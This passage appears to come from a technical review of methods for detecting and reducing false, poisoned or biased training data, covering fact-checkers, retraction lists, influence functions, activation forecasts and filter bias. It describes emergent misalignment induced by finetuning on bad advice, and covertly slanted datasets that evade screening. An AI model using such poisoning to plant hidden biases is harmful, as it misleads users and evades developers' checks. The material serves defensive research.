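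The general detector had learned almost nothing that applied to SciFact, even though its F1 score of 0.52 was not far below PubMedBERT's 0.63. It labelled nearly every claim false and was right 34.9% of the time, which suggests that about 37 of the 106 test claims were false. Flagging all 106 regardless of content would give a precision of 0.349 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.52. PubMedBERT could partly tell false claims from true ones. Its published scores imply that it caught 21 of the 37 false claims and wrongly flagged 9 of the 69 true ones.

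Financial news gives a detector even fewer cues. In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 rewrite news summaries from Yahoo Finance, changing a number, the direction of a movement, the strength of an opinion or the cause of an event. They showed 14 untuned models one paragraph at a time and asked whether it was true. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 54%, about the same as guessing (50%). When the models saw the original beside the altered version and had to name the type of change, the best model was right 97.7% of the time. But naming a change is easier than deciding which version is true, so the difference between the two results exaggerates how much a reference text would help.

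Finetuning seemed to solve the problem in a competition based on this dataset. *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task* (Hoang and Nguyen, 2026) describes the winning entry. Its finetuned Qwen2.5 models reached 96.3% accuracy on the final test, compared with 57.0% for GPT-4.1 given two worked examples. Even a model with half a billion parameters scored 96% during development.

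These scores are suspiciously high. In one pair, Hilton's shares are up 11.2% since the last earnings report in the true paragraph and 0.6% in the false one. The paragraphs are otherwise identical, so no reader could tell from the text alone which is true, as Hoang and Nguyen acknowledge. They also found that missed falsehoods were concentrated among stories with neither version in the training data. A model trained on one version can detect that the other differs from it, which probably explains much of the success. Hoang and Nguyen reject memorisation as the explanation and attribute the misses to the lack of linguistic cues in altered numbers. On either account, the detector would struggle to identify a wrong revenue figure in a company report outside its training data.

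Test sets differ from real corpora in other ways too. SciFact's claims are single sentences, and models may be able to guess some verdicts from the wording alone. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) shows that models trained on SciFact's claims without any evidence still do better than chance. A checker that does well on one test set may also do badly on another. The best checker that Usmanova and colleagues tested on SciFact had a macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for each verdict) of 0.70 on that set, but 0.31 on the social media posts about climate.

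### When most documents are sound

About a third of the biomedical test claims and half of the financial paragraphs were false. In a curated corpus, the share is probably far lower, and this changes what a detector's alarms mean. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 documents are false, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 900 of the 1,000 false documents and 4,950 of the 99,000 sound ones. Only about 15% of the flagged documents (900 of 5,850) are therefore false. In general,

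precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)],

where π is the share of documents that are false, r is the detector's recall and f is the share of sound documents that it wrongly flags. For the same detector, precision varies with π as follows:

| Share of documents that are false | False documents flagged | Sound documents flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
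| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

The detector in the table would have an F1 score of 0.92 on a test set that was half false. PubMedBERT raises false alarms more often, so if 1% of documents were false, only 4% of those it flagged would be. Planted text is even rarer, and 1,800 poisoned passages would be enough to give HC4 the smallest dose that Alber found harmful. The detector in the table would catch 1,620 of them, but it would also flag about 1.8 million sound documents.

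The formula also shows that a developer would gain more precision by reducing false alarms than by improving recall. When 1% of documents are false, perfect recall would raise precision only from 15% to 17%, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 65%. Even the original detector could help human reviewers, who would read 5,850 documents instead of 100,000 and find a false one in about every six or seven. They would still miss the 100 false documents the detector did not flag.

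Longer documents are more likely to be wrongly flagged. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, a sound article with 100 claims has a 63% chance of receiving at least one flag. A developer who discarded every flagged article would lose most of the sound ones of that length. Cutting only the false words would save more text, but models locate them poorly. *MisSpans* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on marking the false words in fake news stories, given the true stories they were based on. None reached an F1 score of 0.5. The two human annotators also disagreed at times about where a false passage began and ended, with an F1 score of 0.70 to 0.76 for exact agreement.

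### Retracted papers

Retractions should be the easiest case, because the journal has already judged the paper and the developer only has to look it up. The Retraction Watch database lists retracted papers with dates and reasons. A program can match these papers to a corpus by DOI, a permanent identifier for each publication, and then by title where the DOI finds no match. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) uses this method.

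Each method misses some papers. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) began with 49,721 records and kept 39,449 after preprocessing that removed those without a DOI. Gracia searched the peS2o corpus by title and year and found that 5 of 150 sampled matches were wrong. PubMed marks retracted articles, but *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) found the mark on only 88.8% of papers with both a PubMed number and a Retraction Watch entry.

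Gracia estimates that peS2o contains about 48% of the retracted health and biology papers in the search, compared with a third of retracted papers overall. But a retraction doesn't prove that a paper's findings are false. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) used AI models to classify 16,663 retraction notices. The models attributed 1,540 to fraud, and the rest included authorship disputes and honest errors.

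Even a perfect match against a retraction list can miss copies of a retracted paper. A preprint has its own DOI and may have a different title, and a blog post that summarises the paper has no entry in any retraction list. A check also goes out of date as more papers are retracted. HC4's copy of S2ORC dates from January 2024. Mohasel Arjomandi counted 4,323 biomedical papers, published between 2015 and 2023, that journals retracted between February 2024 and October 2026. A flawless check on the day of collection would have left any of these papers in the corpus.

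Papers that cite retracted work can spread its claims. Gracia drew 400 retracted papers at random, and of the 397 listed in OpenAlex, 53% had been cited a year or more after retraction. Earlier research cited by Mohasel Arjomandi found that only 5.4% of passages containing such citations mention the retraction, so most readers would not learn of it there. Corpus builders often delete reference lists, as HC4's did, and Gracia found reference lists in only 3 of 3,001 papers checked in peS2o. A developer would therefore need an outside citation database to trace the citing papers.

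Removing every paper that cites retracted work would be wasteful. Mohasel Arjomandi examined 10.5 million biomedical papers using only the citations and retractions known in January 2024, then checked which papers journals later retracted. Journals retracted 0.035% of the papers that cited no retracted work and 0.27% of those that cited one retracted paper. The link was weaker but still clear among papers from the same journal and year, where citing retracted work was associated with three times the odds of retraction.

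But retraction is so rare that even papers citing retracted work are seldom retracted themselves. Of the 1,000 papers that cited the most retracted work, only 9 were later retracted. Dropping all 218,561 papers that cited any retracted work would have removed 683 of the 4,323 papers later retracted, or about one for every 320 dropped. Some of the other dropped papers may also be wrong, since journals don't retract every paper that relied on a bad result.

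Looking up an article's retraction record is more reliable than asking a language model whether it was retracted. The three open models that Thelwall tested identified only 12% to 18% of the retracted articles. They weren't guessing, since all three identified 14 of the same articles, where chance would predict less than one. When they saw only titles and abstracts, they wrongly labelled sound articles as retracted in just 28 of almost 49,000 answers. But if one paper in 1,000 is retracted, these rates imply that about four in five of the articles labelled as retracted would be sound. The models' explanations were also unreliable. One model produced a detailed retraction notice, including a list of plagiarised sources, for an article that had not been retracted.

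The models did much better when the text labelled an article as retracted. Three articles in the comparison set had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models gave the right answer in eight of nine cases. But they could not find retraction-worthy errors themselves. When Thelwall asked whether full articles contained "clear errors" of method, Gemma 3 reported some in at least 97% of articles from every journal. A manual check of 30 articles found two plausible cases.

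### Superseded and contested claims

Superseded claims often lack the fixed answer that a retraction gives a checker, because they may have been correct when written. In 2011, for example, it was accurate to write that nobody could tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. A checker that finds Cochrane's 2019 review may flag that sentence, while one that finds only the earlier review will approve it. The same problem affects tests of the checkers. Saqlain's models searched PubMed as it stood in 2026, but SciFact's labels depend on particular older abstracts, so some answers recorded as mistakes may reflect newer evidence.

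Dates and version labels can help identify outdated claims. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of EU law and asked which version applies. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53.4% of the time, close to chance, and the four larger models mostly chose whichever version came second. When each passage carried its date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, those four chose correctly at least 99% of the time. The labels nearly gave away the answer, but developers can add similar ones from public records. EU publishers link corrections to the acts they amend, and Crossref, which registers DOIs, publishes retraction data.

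Medical reviews seldom replace one another so neatly. A newer trial may be smaller or may have studied different patients, so it isn't right just because it is newer. Two of the four test sets that Usmanova and colleagues used have a separate label for conflicting evidence, but few claims have that label. On one of these two sets, which covers climate claims, no system was right more than 45% of the time. Even if a checker applied the label perfectly, the developer would still have to decide what to do with the text. If doctors disagree about a treatment, deleting one side would make the question look more settled than it is. Keeping both sides, with their dates and sources, preserves the disagreement. Gracia's labels were in the prompt, though, and the study didn't test whether a model learns to use them when they appear in its training text.

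## Tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples

A fact-checker can show that a document is wrong, but not whether it will change what a model says. Some researchers therefore start with something the model does, such as giving dangerous advice, and look for the training examples that caused it. If a few examples cause most of the harm, a developer could remove those and keep the rest.

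### What an influence score estimates

An influence score estimates how much one training example contributed to a given behaviour. The direct way to measure this is to retrain the model without the example and see what changes. Doing this for every example in a finetuning set of 5,900 would take 5,900 more training runs, and it would still miss examples that matter only in combination. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to software for this work, notes that an exact answer would require a run for every possible subset of the data, or 2 to the power of 5,900 runs in this case.

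Influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics, replace the retraining with calculus. If a developer gave example *m* slightly more weight in training, the behaviour would change at the rate

dφ/dw(m) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(m, θ).

Here w(m) is the example's weight, θ stands for the trained model's parameters, and φ is a number that measures the behaviour. The gradient ∇φ lists how much φ would change with a small increase in each parameter. The loss ℓ is large when the model predicts the example badly, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of that loss. The minus sign is there because training lowers the loss by moving the parameters against ∇ℓ. The ᵀ means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

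The Hessian, H, is a table that describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the parameters move. Some parameter changes would make the model much worse on the other training examples, which limits how far the parameters move in those directions. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this by shrinking the predicted change in those directions and enlarging it in directions that affect the other examples little.

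In an invented model with two parameters, φ rises by 1 for each unit increase in either parameter. The curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second. Example A pushes the first parameter up with a strength of 3, and example B pushes the second up with a strength of 1. A's influence is 3/10 = 0.3 and B's is 1/0.5 = 2, so B has more influence despite its weaker push, because the curvature is lower for its parameter.

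The exact calculation is infeasible for a language model because H has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 49 quintillion entries. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop before that.

Researchers commonly use one of two approximations. EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and builds its part of H from two much smaller tables. One describes the signals entering the layer, and the other describes how the loss responds to the signals leaving it. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this replaces 256 trillion entries with 32 million. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first to apply this method to large language models, using models with up to 52 billion parameters.

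Gradient similarity leaves out H altogether. It measures only whether training on an example pushes the parameters in the direction that increases the behaviour:

similarity = −(∇φ · ∇ℓ) / (|∇φ| |∇ℓ|).

In the invented model, A and B both score 0.71, so the difference between them disappears.

Quirke and colleagues checked several methods by retraining GPT-2 400 times and comparing predicted effects with real ones. The rank correlation (1 would mean perfect predictions) was 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.98 for MAGIC, which traces effects back through every step of training. However, only developers who control the training run and save the model's intermediate states can use MAGIC.

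### Bad advice with unequal effects

Even rough scores may be useful if they identify the worst examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (September 2026), researchers at EleutherAI tested this on emergent misalignment, the wider misbehaviour that finetuning on wrong advice can cause. They finetuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples from each of OpenAI's sets of bad advice about careers, cars and education.

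To measure the behaviour, they asked the finetuned model each of 44 questions ten times, and another model scored the answers from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). They compared each score with the average for the same question, so that answers above and below the average counted in opposite directions. Without this comparison, the method would also have picked out examples that merely taught the model to give advice or to write in English.

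The team then removed a fifth of the examples, finetuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest and asked the questions again. It ran each experiment 12 times with different random settings. As a comparison, it also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. The results for career advice were as follows:

| Examples removed before finetuning | Misaligned answers |
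|---|---:|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | about 45% |
| 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

These influence scores came from EK-FAC, and gradient similarity did almost as well. An example's length and the model's loss on it were of little use.

Removing the most influential examples still left two in five answers misaligned. The remaining 4,720 examples all contained bad advice, and far fewer are enough to cause misalignment. Training on a random 5% of the full set, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it, though the rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on the sample.

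The likely reason is that the examples are redundant. If OpenAI's explanation is right, finetuning strengthens a bad character that the model already learned in pretraining, so each example has much the same effect. A single pass through 1% of the set made little difference. But when the team repeated the most influential 1% for as many steps as the full set would take, most of the misalignment returned. Repeating the least influential 1% barely raised the rate of misalignment. These sets contained only bad advice, so the result does not mean that a dataset with 5% bad advice would do the same damage.

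The team also sorted the examples by influence score, divided them into tenths and trained a model on each tenth. As influence decreased, the misalignment rate mostly fell from one tenth to the next. The rate for the most influential tenth was 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the rate for the least influential tenth was 20 points below it. Part of the difference may reflect how well a model learns the bad advice itself. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave misaligned answers within the training subject slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full set.

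WildGuard's weak results are surprising because it is excellent at telling bad advice from good. On an equal mixture of the two, its AUC (the probability that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one) was 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet when the team removed a fifth of this mixture, filtering by influence left the model slightly less misaligned than filtering with WildGuard did.

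Both results can be true because the AUC counts every bad example equally, while the benefit of a filter depends on how much damage each removed example would have done. Half of the mixture was bad, so a filter that removes only a fifth of it must leave most of the bad advice in place, and its benefit depends on which bad examples it removes. About 4% of the examples at either end of EK-FAC's ranking were on the wrong side, compared with none of WildGuard's, but the bad examples that EK-FAC removed were more damaging. EK-FAC's advantage here was small, and WildGuard would probably be better at removing all the bad advice. The original sets contained no good advice to separate. WildGuard classed every example as unsafe, so the team could rank them only by the classifier's confidence, which nobody had calibrated for that purpose.

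The team could not establish what makes an example influential. Many of the most influential examples are absurd, such as advice to explain a three-year career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Wrongness and overconfidence were moderately correlated with influence, but selecting examples by those qualities changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence. Using a different model, OpenAI had found that subtle errors were slightly more harmful than obvious ones.

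A training example's influence also varies from model to model. Finetuning the same model with different random seeds produced influence scores that correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and sometimes negative for careers and education. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than others. Scores from Qwen and Llama models still helped somewhat in filtering OLMo's data, but OLMo's own scores worked better. A developer finetuning a closed model therefore can't rely on an open one to identify the same examples.

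### Where the scores mislead

The bad-advice sets were a favourable test because every example pushed the model the same way. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied a subtler behaviour, declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. In four open models, they selected the 2.5% of finetuning examples with the highest or lowest scores and either deleted them or doubled their weight. The effects were unstable and sometimes went against the prediction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples changed the behaviour in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting answers in random examples. The scores therefore helped to find examples that mattered but did not reliably predict the effect of deleting them.

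To correct a false claim, a developer would want to find the training sentences it came from. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this with true facts in small GPT-2-type models. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that linked the two halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For each fact that only the first model learned, they examined the ten highest-scoring sentences. At most 26% of these sentences mentioned both halves, or 35% for models trained on a different corpus. With K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, 66% mentioned only one half. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

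That is much better than chance, since the relevant sentences are very rare among the roughly five million searched. But a developer who deleted the top ten would mostly delete harmless text. Deleting the right sentences may not be enough either. The published accuracy implies that the first model had learned about 660 of the well-covered facts, and that the second could still reproduce about 400 of them. The second model may have relied on indirect clues or on mentions that the filter missed.

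Influence functions are also slow. In *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), they took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the work on H⁻¹. A simpler method took 57 seconds. It uses a direction in the untuned model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as malice, and measures how far each example's activity points that way. This method worked well when the training examples resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely on faulty solutions to maths problems, which contain nothing that looks malicious.

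The quick method did well on a real collection of assistant conversations. Finetuning on the 5% it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as finetuning on everything, and the model's malice score was 0.8 instead of 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Forecasting a dataset's effects before training

The EleutherAI team had to finetune a model before it could calculate any scores. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast a dataset's effects without that step. They pass each training example through the untuned model and record the internal activity at its last token. For each layer *l* of the network, they take the average over all *n* examples:

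h(l) = [h(1, l) + h(2, l) + … + h(n, l)] / n.

They then put test questions to the untuned model and add this average to its own activity a(l) as it answers:

a′(l) = a(l) + α h(l),

where α sets the strength. If the answers become biased or unsafe, finetuning on the dataset should have a similar effect.

The team tested the method on datasets with a hidden slant. One made models favour pandas, although people and language models had screened out anything that seemed related to pandas. Keyword searches and GPT-4o detected no risk in any of these sets. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the favoured animal, place or leader:

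| Favoured item | Before finetuning | Forecast | After finetuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The one for Reagan was far too low, and the one for New York was in the wrong direction. The team also reported the best result from a range of values of α, and a developer would not know which value was best before seeing the outcome.

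Forecasting took between 10% and 27% of the computing time of a trial finetuning run, or about 20% by the team's own summary. Because it is faster than a trial run, it could serve as an early warning, but a forecast of no problems would be little evidence that a dataset is sound. The forecast covers the dataset as a whole and doesn't identify which examples are responsible for a problem. The team did not test datasets in which only some examples are slanted, and averaging would probably dilute the signal from a few false answers among thousands of sound ones.

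After a trial run, a developer can estimate how far bad behaviour will spread by measuring it in one subject. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, finetuned five open models on unsafe medical or sports advice. The rate of unsafe answers within the training subject predicted the rate in other subjects, such as cooking or home repairs, and the relationship was similar across models. When one model was left out of the calculation, the relationship found in the others typically explained about two-thirds of the variation in that model's rates in other subjects.

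### Reading the subject of finetuning from inside the model

An outsider who has a finished model but not its training data can still learn something about the data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare a finetuned model with the original. They give both models the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the activity in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For token position *j*, they calculate

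δ(j) = average of [h(finetuned, j) − h(original, j)].

Although the web text is unrelated to the finetuning, δ usually indicates what the finetuning was about. The researchers convert δ into the words it makes most likely. For a model finetuned on risky financial advice, these words included "stocks" and "investments". The researchers also add a strengthened copy of δ to the finetuned model's activity as it writes, which makes the model produce text resembling its finetuning data.

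They gave these results to an AI agent, let it ask the models five questions and had it describe the finetuning. Across 33 finetuned models, 20 of which had learned invented facts, the agent identified at least the general subject in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. Details were harder to recover, and the agent with the results scored at least four out of five for only 30% of the models. It might find that a model had been finetuned on text about baking, but not which false instructions the model had learned.

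The trace seems to arise because the finetuning data is narrow. When every document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring baking. Mixing in ordinary web text removes that advantage. Adding one ordinary document for every ten finetuning documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer identify the subject reliably. Most of the models still learned the false facts fairly well, though one did noticeably less well.

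Finetuning on a broader specialist field left weaker traces, and general chat training left almost none, so a medical model trained on a varied corpus may show little sign of what it was trained on. Mixing in ordinary text may also weaken the traces, and developers have a good reason to do this because it helps a model retain what it already knows. The absence of a trace is therefore not evidence that the finetuning data was sound.

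### Matching answers to training text

Influence functions require too much computation for a corpus of trillions of tokens, but a program can search a corpus that large for the exact words in a model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose full training text is public. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

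The program is fast because it uses an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so it can look up a passage as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. For each token in the model's answer, it finds the longest passage starting there that also appears in the corpus. It keeps the passages that are long and contain unusual words, then displays up to ten documents containing each one.

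Searching the training data for a model's exact words would suit an error with distinctive wording, such as "vegetative electron microscopy". A wrong dose is harder to trace, because the model may phrase it differently from the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar weakness with computer code. After the researchers renamed the variables and functions, the tracing tool OLMoTrace was ineffective at finding the source of passages longer than 15 tokens.

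Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of a model's answer or as evidence that the answer is true. The model may have learned the claim from other documents that word it differently. A match can also make a false claim look better supported than it is, for example when the matching document is a retracted paper.

### Who can use each method

| Method | Access required | Who can use it |
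|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC or gradient similarity | The training examples and the finetuned model's parameters | A team finetuning an open model, or the provider of a closed one |
| MAGIC | Control of the training run, with intermediate states saved | The team that trains the model |
| Quick scores from internal activity, or a forecast before training | The dataset and the untuned model's internal activity | A team preparing to finetune an open model, or the provider of a closed one |
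| Reading the subject of finetuning | The parameters of the original and finetuned models | Anyone, if both models are public |
| OLMoTrace | The full training text and an answer from the model | Anyone, for the OLMo models; otherwise only someone who holds the full training text |

A company that finetunes a closed model through the provider's online service has the training examples but not the model's parameters, so the provider would have to calculate the influence scores. The company could still use the simpler check from Graham and colleagues, which involves putting a few training examples in a prompt and seeing whether the answers change. A hospital that only buys access to a closed medical model has neither the training text nor the parameters, so it cannot use any of the methods in the table.

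## Filtering and reweighting the data

A developer who controls the training text can act on the results of detectors and influence scores. The simplest step is to delete the suspect documents. The developer can also keep every document but change how much each one counts in training, or change the proportions of the sources. Rewriting sentences is the most drastic step, because it adds statements to the corpus that no doctor or lawyer made.

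### Removing documents

Filtering by influence score reduced misbehaviour a little in the experiments on bad advice, but builders of large corpora use filters that need less computation. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models to see which filters were used. A word list removes any text that contains a listed term. A toxicity classifier estimates how likely a text is to be abusive and removes it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A quality classifier learns to tell a reference collection, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages, and removes pages that differ too much from the reference. None of these filters tests whether a statement is true, so they affect skew and abuse more than false claims.

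Researchers have known for some years that such filters remove text by and about minorities. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word list removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. In 2022 Gururangan and colleagues tested GPT-3's quality filter. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the filter was more likely to rate text as high quality if it came from wealthier, urban and larger schools. *AboutMe* (2024) extended this work to ten quality and English-language filters, using website creators' descriptions of themselves.

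*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports the size of the effect in C4. The word list removed 8% of all documents (about 30 million of 395 million), but 37% of those that a classifier labelled as African American Language, reducing their number from 447,032 to 280,604. But the classifier is unreliable. Native speakers found features of the language in fewer than half of the labelled texts they checked, and many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. Nearly 15% of the labelled documents also overlapped with hip hop lyrics, which often contain words on the list.

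Newer filters show a similar pattern. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters on web text, and 13 of them were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to web pages that mention real people and counted the mentions each filter removed. They used "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and for related minorities in Western countries. Four of the filters gave these results:

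| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed more mentions of women, and the quality classifiers removed more mentions of men. Some of the removals of women were probably intended, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed. The quality classifiers were poor at removing abuse, and kept harmful sentences at a higher rate than sentences overall. The one based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that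 other filters had flagged as harmful, while the one based on Reddit links kept 55% and 69.3%.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's word list accounted for 76.8% of the flagged sentences about transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those about people who are not transgender. The figures were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men. Because the sample contains only flagged sentences, these shares do not show how much of all text about each group a developer would lose. HateBase, a list of slurs, flagged transgender mentions less often than others (3.5% against 5.7%) because it lacks the relevant vocabulary.

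Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The team had chosen many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so this figure probably overstates how often they are wrong. Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged a sentence describing how doctors scrape a wart to look for tiny blood clots. One student objected that removing it would deprive people with warts of health information.

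Filtering can also make a model worse at recognising the kind of text the filter removed, which Keeling's therapy chatbot would need to do. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 experiment by Longpre and colleagues in which models trained without toxic text became worse at identifying it.

There is some evidence that these faults are smaller in careful filters than in crude ones. Three of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested did not favour white English, and two of those three included Wikipedia in their reference texts. In the 2026 audit, C4's word list flagged 99.3% of the sample's sentences about Central Americans, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1% and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, flagged 0.4%. Replacing a word list with a classifier therefore reduces the loss but doesn't make it even, since Dolma's classifier also removed mentions of Western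 women at three times the rate of mentions of Western men.

Developers can sometimes correct a specific fault in a filter. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a quality classifier that favoured short texts because its reference texts were shorter than the web pages. The researchers retrained it on longer reference texts to reduce this bias, but warn that such faults are hard to spot. Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing how often a filter flags each group and consulting members of the groups affected.

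Even careful filtering requires agreement on what to remove. C4's word list removed many texts that stereotype Black people. Native speakers judged 24.5% of the remaining African American Language texts to be stereotyping and 28.9% to be inappropriate for a model to write. But the three judges agreed little about which texts these were, so a filter based on one judge's choices would not have satisfied the other two.

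### Weighting examples

Reweighting keeps all the documents and changes how much each contributes to training. If ℓ(x, θ) is the loss of a model with parameters θ on document *x*, training minimises

L(θ) = [w₁ ℓ(x₁, θ) + w₂ ℓ(x₂, θ) + … + wₙ ℓ(xₙ, θ)] / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where each w is a weight. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1.

Suppose a corpus has 800 documents about one group of patients and 200 about another. To give the groups equal influence, a developer divides half of the total, 500, by the number of documents in each group. Each document about the first group gets a weight of 500/800 = 0.625, and each document about the second gets 500/200 = 2.5.

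This balance makes the training signal less reliable, because half of it now comes from 200 documents. The effective sample size measures the loss:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640.

An average over the weighted corpus is about as reliable as one over 640 equally weighted documents. An error in the smaller set also counts four times as much as one in the larger set, so a developer who plans to raise the weight of some documents has more reason to check them for false claims.

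Weighting cannot supply facts that the smaller set lacks. If none of the 200 documents describes a drug's side effects in those patients, increasing the documents' weight will not teach the model about those effects. A higher weight also does not correct an association in the text. In Keeling's example of psychiatric notes, giving more weight to notes about Black patients would strengthen the link between those patients and the term "non-compliant".

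The weights can also lose their effect during training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that weights influence a neural network early in training but matter less with each pass through the data, if the network can classify every training example correctly. Roughly, once the loss on an example is close to zero, multiplying it by 2.5 changes little. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained these findings mathematically. A language model trained on a large corpus for a single pass seldom predicts it nearly perfectly, so the problem is more likely in finetuning, where developers may repeat a small dataset many times.

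Weights can apply to contributors as well as documents. In federated finetuning, organisations such as hospitals train copies of one model on their own records and send a central server only the changes to its parameters. Zhao, Fang and colleagues, in *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, have the server measure the bias b(i) of each contributor's model and assign it the weight

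w(i) = exp(−λ b(i)) / [exp(−λ b(1)) + … + exp(−λ b(C))],

where C is the number of contributors and a larger λ penalises bias more. They report that this consistently reduced bias. However, the server measures bias with parts of the same two benchmarks that the team used to judge the results, which may make the method look better than it would on other tests.

### Protecting the worst-served group

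Equal influence does not guarantee equal accuracy, because one group's cases may be harder to learn. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) concentrates on whichever group the model currently serves worst. It looks for the parameters that minimise

max over groups g of [average of ℓ(x, θ) over the documents in g].

Suppose the average loss is 1.0 on the 800 documents and 2.0 on the 200, for an overall average of 1.2. A change to the model lowers the loss on the 800 to 0.8 and raises the loss on the 200 to 2.3. The overall average falls to 1.1, so ordinary training would accept the change, but group DRO would reject it because the worst group's loss has risen.

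Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on BERT. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, and a model that relies on them fails on the exceptions. The examples were divided into six groups. The smallest, in which the sentence contains such a word but follows from the other, had 1,521 of the 206,175 examples.

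When the team trained the model until it fitted its training data almost perfectly, group DRO achieved 66.4% accuracy on the worst group, only slightly better than the 65.7% from ordinary training. By then the training loss was close to zero for every group, so no group had a much higher loss for group DRO to reduce. When the team stopped training early, group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%.

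The method needs a group label for every training example. Hospital records may include one, but a journal article may cover several groups or name none. A group's loss may also be high because its records are full of errors, in which case the method would give those errors more weight in training. The experiments used BERT and image classifiers, so they don't show how well the method works for models that write long answers.

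### Choosing the mixture of sources

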